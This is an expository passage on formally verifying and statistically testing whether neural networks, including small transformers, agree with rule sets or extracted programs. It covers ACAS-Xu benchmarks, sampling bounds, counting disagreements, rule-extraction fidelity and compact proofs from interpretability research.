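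In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that a set of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions satisfy several properties that any sensible system should have. For example, the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. Until then, specialised solvers had handled only networks with a single layer of 10 or 20 hidden units.

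The ten properties from that work are now a standard benchmark. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026, three solvers answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 queries, which apparently test the property that had taken Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours per network. PyRAT was several thousand times faster, partly because of newer hardware.

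These results do not prove that the networks agree with the table. The properties are general safety requirements, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give different advice from the table in many situations. Katz and colleagues made only one direct comparison with the table, which covered a single property and confirmed a disagreement.

If each row stores five four-byte scores, the table's roughly 2 gigabytes hold about 100 million rows. At one second per row, a full comparison would take one computer about three years, or a thousand computers a little over a day. Many rows should take less than a second, because each covers a small box on which most units are stable. One would also have to define the table's output between grid points. If the system uses the nearest grid point, each row is a rule with a constant output. If it interpolates in all five inputs at once, the formula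 multiplies inputs together and the conditions are no longer linear.

So computing time does not rule out a full comparison. But the comparison would almost certainly find disagreements, mostly where the advice changes from one row to the next, because a network with 13,000 parameters cannot reproduce every detail of such a table.

Engineers have therefore looked for ways to use the networks despite the disagreements. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid design in which the networks are backed up by a conventional component called a safety net. According to a talk by Pagetti (2023), the safety net takes over where the networks do not reproduce the table well. A safety net can be a sparse lookup table that stores only the situations in which the network's advice needs correcting.

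Exact checks fit this design. A solver can check the table row by row. The system can then use the network wherever the solver proves agreement, and keep the stored row wherever the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The combined system agrees with the table everywhere, although the networks alone do not. How much memory this saves depends on how many rows have to stay. A 2022 follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, describes how such evidence could support an application for approval under the aviation standard then in preparation.

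### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are much harder targets because they are not piecewise linear. Their central operation, attention, computes a weighted average of vectors v_1, v_2, and so on, one for each position in the text. The weight for position j is

e^(q·k_j) / (e^(q·k_1) + e^(q·k_2) + …).

The vectors q, k_j and v_j all depend on the input, so attention multiplies unknowns by each other, takes exponentials and divides. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own standard deviation.

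Attention lacks most of what makes ReLU networks checkable. Once a solver has fixed which ReLU units are on, only a linear program is left, but no finite list of on/off choices makes attention linear. A solver can bound each curve in attention between straight lines and tighten the bounds by splitting the input ranges, but the bounds never become exact. They can still prove claims that hold with some margin, such as most claims that allow a tolerance.

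The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, far fewer than models in practical use, and they classify about 60 percent of their images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. For changes of at most 1/255 per colour value, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 local claims and Vibecheck proved 111.

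ACT, a solver from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. That may be a real advance, but this benchmark is a weak test of correctness. Its designers had removed every image for which they found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Transformers with few inputs are easier to check. One benchmark contains networks of up to 68 million parameters, some with a vision transformer, that generate a road image from five numbers and then estimate the distance to the car in it. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 queries, each of which let the five numbers vary only within small ranges.

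The competition's language benchmark has 1,080 queries about classifiers that recognise, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every query within 20 seconds. But the proofs cover only a small ReLU network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, not the language model that first turns each sentence into numbers. Each query covers a box around the numbers for some rewordings of one sentence. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and most points inside it don't correspond to any sentence.

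Manino and colleagues, who tested software verifiers on network code, describe work on language models themselves as well under way, but note that networks with more than a few million units remain a challenge even for the best verifiers. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen that works towards bounds for large GPT models. Researchers have also proved lower bounds on accuracy for very small transformers.

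Unlike networks with real-valued inputs, language models have finitely many possible inputs, because each input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) of limited length. With limited-precision arithmetic, an algorithm could in principle run the model on all of them, and a counterexample is a piece of text that anyone with the model can check. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens and about 10^4,699 sequences of a thousand.

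Even with unlimited computing time, deciding agreement requires a rule set that specifies an output for every input, and nobody has written one for most of what language models do. A rule as simple as "if the user asks whether you are a machine, say yes" depends on the meaning of the user's message. No one knows how to express that condition exactly in terms of tokens, so a solver has nothing to compare the model with.

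### The largest whole-domain checks

The table lists the largest checks over a whole domain for each method, leaving out comparisons of a network with an exact copy of itself. None compares a trained network with a full rule set that someone wrote independently of it.

| Method | What it checked | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SMT solver (Z3) | equal labels for two separately trained networks with 65 hidden units in all | 10 | agreement proved in 182 s |
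| Mixed-integer programming (Gurobi) | pairs of digit classifiers with fewer than 100 hidden units in all | 64 | a counterexample for every pair within a minute, no proof of agreement |
| Region enumeration (Hyperlyve) | all 6,370,164 linear regions of a network with 512 hidden units | 8 | complete list in 940 s |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | one threshold for lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters | 2 | all 32 decided, at most 10 min each |
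| Bound propagation with branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | two inequalities for controller certificates with up to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 | all 12 decided, about 90 s each at most |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | satisfiability of 3-SAT formulas encoded in networks with up to 35,000 parameters | 2 to 100 | all 100 decided, about 100 s each at most |

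## What testing on samples establishes

Researchers who claim that a rule set matches a network have usually run both on a sample of inputs and counted how often the outputs agree, rather than using a solver. A random sample gives a precise guarantee about how often the two models disagree, but it can't show that they never do.

### How much n clean tests prove

Suppose we draw n inputs independently from some distribution, and on each draw the network and the rule set give different outputs with probability p, the disagreement rate. The chance that they agree on all n draws is

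(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If the disagreement rate p is 3/n or more, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent draws is at most e^(−3), or about 5 percent. After n draws without a disagreement, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 draws, that bound is 0.03 percent. The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate is 3/n or more, this procedure will wrongly conclude that it is lower at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the network and the rule set agree on all inputs.

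The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it holds even for networks too large for any solver. It also applies to the deployed program, including its rounding.

Take the small network N, which outputs the larger of x1 and x2 on the unit square, and the faulty rule, now with the threshold x2 + δ in place of x2 + 0.1. The outputs differ where x2 < x1 < x2 + δ. The half of the square below the diagonal has area 1/2, and the rule is right on the part of it where x1 ≥ x2 + δ, a triangle with two sides of length 1 − δ. The disagreeing area is therefore

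1/2 − (1 − δ)²/2 = δ − δ²/2.

If we compare only the labels, again with a cutoff of 0.5, the models disagree on a triangle of area δ²/2. The table shows how many uniform draws give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one disagreement.

| Disagreement | Rate | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, δ = 0.1 | 9.5% | about 30 |
| Labels, δ = 0.1 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| Outputs, δ = 0.001 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
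| Labels, δ = 0.001 | 0.00005% | about 6 million |
| One of 2^30 yes/no inputs | 0.00000009% | about 3.2 billion |

A single ReLU unit is enough for the last row. With 30 inputs that are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x1 + … + x30 − 29) outputs 1 if every input is 1, and 0 otherwise. It differs from the rule "always output 0" at one of 1,073,741,824 input combinations. That combination is obvious from the weights, but 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 in 107,000 chance of finding it. Random testing takes longer on average than trying each combination once, because it can repeat combinations. If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the region where the unit and the rule disagree has a volume of 1/30!, or about 4 · 10^−33.

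The guarantee also requires that nobody adjusts the rules to the test inputs. Many extraction algorithms test their rules, repair them and test again, and after enough rounds some bad rule set is likely to pass by luck. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), which extracts automata from networks that accept or reject their input, avoids this by using a larger sample each time. In round i, the sample size is

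(ln(1/α) + i · ln 2) / ε,

where ε is the disagreement rate to rule out and α is the total probability of error. Each round may then err with only half the probability of the round before, so the error probabilities of all rounds add up to at most α. For ε = 0.1 percent and α = 5 percent, the first round takes about 3,700 draws and the tenth about 9,900.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound holds only for the distribution that the test inputs came from. Suppose x1 and x2 are two sensors' readings of the same quantity and always differ by less than 0.001. With δ = 0.001, the network and the faulty rule then disagree whenever x1 is the larger reading, which may be half the time. They disagree on only 0.1 percent of uniformly distributed inputs. In general, if no set of inputs is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the disagreement rate can grow by a factor of at most c.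 In the sensor example, a rate of one half would require c to be at least 500.

An adversary who can choose the input needs only one disagreement, so a low rate offers little protection.

Rare inputs can also matter most. A test of a collision-avoidance system on typical flights may include almost no cases with another aircraft nearby. If one case in 100,000 is a close encounter, 10,000 tests will probably include none, and a clean result is almost no evidence about how the system handles close encounters. The remedy is to sample the important situations separately. For example, each leaf of a decision tree with 100 leaves can be tested on its own inputs. For 95 percent confidence in all 100 bounds at once, the constant 3 has to rise to ln(20 · 100), or about 7.6. Showing that the disagreement rate is below 1 percent at every leaf then takes 760 clean draws per leaf, or 76,000 in total.

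### Counting the disagreements

One could try to compute the disagreement rate exactly instead of estimating it, but this is hard. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs on a finite grid that violate a given property is #P-complete. #P ("sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting an instance's certificates, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the clamp network from the hardness proof disagrees with "always output 0" once for every satisfying assignment of its formula, so counting disagreements is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

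Marzari and colleagues give an exact algorithm for counting the inputs that violate a property. It uses a solver to check whether a region contains inputs that violate the property, inputs that satisfy it, or both. If the region contains only one kind, the algorithm counts all its inputs as that kind. Otherwise, it splits the region in half and repeats the check on each half. For a toy network with two input variables, it finds violations at 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, or 87.7 percent. According to Marzari and colleagues, the algorithm is impractical for even moderately large networks.

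One approximate method for counting violations repeatedly cuts the region at the median of sampled violations and keeps one half at random, until an exact count is feasible. It then doubles the count once for every cut. The result is correct on average because each half is equally likely to be kept. To get a lower bound that is rarely too high, the method divides the result by a safety factor and takes the smallest value from several runs. With a safety factor of 2, a single run exceeds the true count with probability at most 1/2, so ten independent runs all exceed it with probability below 0.1 percent. Applying the method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violations.

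About 10,000 randomly drawn inputs are enough to estimate the disagreement rate of any two models to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. Counting the disagreements exactly, or telling a tiny rate from zero, remains hard.

### Fidelity in rule extraction

Researchers in rule extraction usually report fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the rules give the network's output. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers with 81 distinct methods, the oldest from 1988. All but three of the methods aim to describe the whole network. The great majority approximate it, typically by training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce its predictions. Nothing in this approach guarantees exact agreement, so any evidence of agreement has to come from testing.

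El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which compares the rules with the true answers, and from completeness, the share of examples that the rules cover. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the rules agree with the network. If each is right on 95 percent of inputs, they may disagree on as many as 10 percent. Wurm adds that "fidelity" and "completeness" often refer in the literature to agreement with the training data, not with the network.

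Even perfect fidelity can be weak evidence. On 500 fresh random inputs, it shows only that the disagreement rate is below 0.6 percent. If the algorithm learned the rules from the test inputs, the 3/n bound doesn't apply.

At least one method in the review, Thrun's validity interval analysis, goes beyond testing. It uses linear programs to propagate a rule's conditions through the network and check whether they are consistent with the rule's conclusion. Modern solvers compute bounds in a similar way, so work on verifying extracted rules seems to go back further than Wurm suggests.

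In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with rules, logic or programs. They found that evaluation methods vary widely, and their first recommendation is to report faithfulness alongside accuracy.

### Programs extracted from transformers

Recent interpretability work extracts programs as well as rules. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They prove that an exact translation exists if each layer normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, that translation has 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduces to three.

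The theorem covers the long program, but people will read the short one. The evidence for the short program is a test on random strings of up to 150 symbols. Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if its predictions match the transformer's on at least 90 percent of these strings. They found faithful programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and for nine of 14 formal languages for which the transformer worked on strings longer than those it was trained on. This is good evidence that the programs capture the main mechanism, but weak evidence of agreement, since a program can pass while differing from the transformer on one string in ten.

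A perfect score can mislead too. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied transformers whose design allows them to be converted directly into Python code. One task was to report how often each symbol in the input occurs. One program got every answer in its random test right, but failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. It correctly counted seven but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven and the program had no label for it.

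Lee and colleagues ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs and found that it was wrong on 42. Each of those 42 inputs contained some symbol six or seven times. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 errors 78 percent of the time.

These tests compare a model with its task, which is itself a short rule set. The extracted program can also differ from the network it came from, because the network can blend several options during training while the program has to use one. On an addition task, a network at one stage of training got 90.5 percent of answers right, while the program extracted from it at that stage got 14.2 percent right.

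### Testing every input

If the number of possible inputs is finite and small, testing every input shows whether the network and the rule set agree. A standard test case in interpretability research is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 113², or 12,769, possible inputs, so a computer can compare the transformer with the formula on all of them almost instantly. Adding three numbers would give about 1.4 million possible inputs, and adding ten would give about 3 · 10^20.

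Exhaustive testing can be faster than a solver, even for transformers. For one program, Lee and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3, which took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of length seven (including a start marker). At length eight it had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the program on all 279,936 inputs and found no errors. After they retrained five symbol-counting models with more examples of high counts, all five were correct on all 335,922 inputs. For sorting, a similar change to the training data raised the average number of errors from 11 to 48 out of 19,530, a difference that a small random test could easily have missed.

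Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to compare symbolic programs with circuits, which are small parts of a transformer that carry out one task. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the circuits for choosing a closing quotation mark or a closing bracket agreed with their programs on all 128 inputs per task. Somani acknowledges that testing every input would have shown this too. The solver is more useful for showing that the choice stays the same if every value entering the final step changes by up to 0.01, because that claim covers infinitely many cases.

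Somani also proved agreement on 1,280 prompts for a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model. However, Somani had modified the model by removing its layer normalisation, replacing the relevant attention heads with programs and retraining the parts that read their output. The proof covers only the choice between a single and a double quotation mark. Small circuits found by the usual methods were repeatedly almost right but failed on inputs outside the data used to find them. For brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

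Agreement on every input doesn't show how the network computes its answers. A table of 12,769 sums and a formula for addition modulo 113 give the same output for every input, so testing outputs can't show which better describes the network's internal workings.

### Searching where a disagreement is likely

On larger domains, a directed search often finds counterexamples far sooner than random draws. For the faulty rule with δ = 0.001, one can test an input just across the rule's threshold. At (0.5009, 0.5), the network outputs 0.5009 and the rule outputs 0.5, so this one test replaces about 3,000 random ones. For the unit with 30 inputs, the output is 0 on almost all inputs, so it can't guide a search. But the weighted sum inside the unit rises each time an input switches from 0 to 1, and a search that keeps increasing this sum reaches the counterexample in at most 30 steps.

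If a directed search finds no disagreement, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the inputs were not drawn at random. An earlier method for extracting automata combined random sampling with a search over the internal states of a recurrent network. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* uses only random sampling, which works for any type of network and comes with a guarantee, but can't target inputs where disagreement is more likely. A tester can do both and report the results separately.

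### Compact proofs

Reverse engineering can also make proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent across the models.

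Gross and colleagues found that the models' attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest number dominates, and the head then copies it to the output. With this explanation, a proof can skip most sequences.

In the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7, the largest number is 50, and the last number, which also affects the output directly, is 7. Attention computes a weighted average, so the combined influence of 12 and 31 is a mixture of their separate influences. If the model is right on all sequences that end in 7 and contain only 50, 7 and 12, and on those that end in 7 and contain only 50, 7 and 31, it is also right on the original sequence. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

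Still shorter proofs treat many small numbers as one group and assume the worst case for the group. This can make the bound much looser than necessary. For example, if two terms are y and −y, for some y between 0 and 1, their sum is always 0, but a proof that minimises each term separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1. Gross and colleagues tighten such bounds by moving the part that depends on y from one term to the other before minimising, which makes the bound in this example exactly 0. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

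| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving shared parts between terms | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Group small numbers and simplify the last number's direct effect | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, with a standard bound on the error of the simplification | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

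The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. But it proves only a minimum accuracy, not agreement on every input, and leaves up to 4.7 percent of the sequences, nearly 800,000, without a guarantee. A random test of 10,000 sequences would estimate the accuracy much more precisely, but with a 5 percent chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. The proof avoids that risk and identifies particular sequences on which the model is certain to be right.

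A compact proof also measures how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, because a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues saw the first effect in their models, where certain proofs of the same length could guarantee higher accuracy when a model's attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

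The main obstacle is the error from whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of the matrices used to compute the attention weights separately. Each approximation had a small error, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small when combined. The problem is probably worse in deeper networks.

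Later researchers wrote compact proofs for transformers that perform modular addition and related algebraic operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again led to better bounds, but people had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using this method on larger models. The paper explores whether a crosscoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal values into simpler features, could supply the structure for a proof.

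*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this approach and compact proofs work only on small models so far. According to *BlockCert* (2025), most extracted mechanisms have no explicit guarantee over any specified set of inputs.

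### When high fidelity is enough

High fidelity is often enough to explain what a network usually does, and requiring exact agreement can make the explanation less useful. An exact rule set may need a separate formula for each of millions of linear regions, and readers would learn little from it. A list of ten rules that matches the network on 99 percent of realistic inputs is more useful, as long as its users know that percentage and which inputs it was measured on.

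People tend to ask for explanations of unusual decisions, where the rules are most likely to fail, but anyone with access to both models can run them on the input in question and withhold the explanation if the outputs differ. Rules that give the right output for the wrong reason are harder to deal with. Suppose every patient over 80 in a hospital's records takes a certain drug, and nobody else does. The rules "over 80" and "takes the drug" then have the same fidelity on those records, however many patients one tests. Their outputs differ only when the hospital changes who gets the drug.

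Safety claims often contain the word "never", which random sampling cannot establish on a large domain. Testing can in principle be enough for requirements about rates. Showing that a controller breaks a rule less than once in a billion uses takes about 3 billion random draws without a violation, which a small network can process in 50 minutes at a million runs per second. But the simulator that generates the inputs would have to be accurate about events that happen once in a billion uses. That assumption is hard to defend, and it fails if someone can choose the inputs. A proof doesn't need the assumption because it covers every input in its domain, and a "never" claim requires a proof when the domain is too large to test exhaustively.
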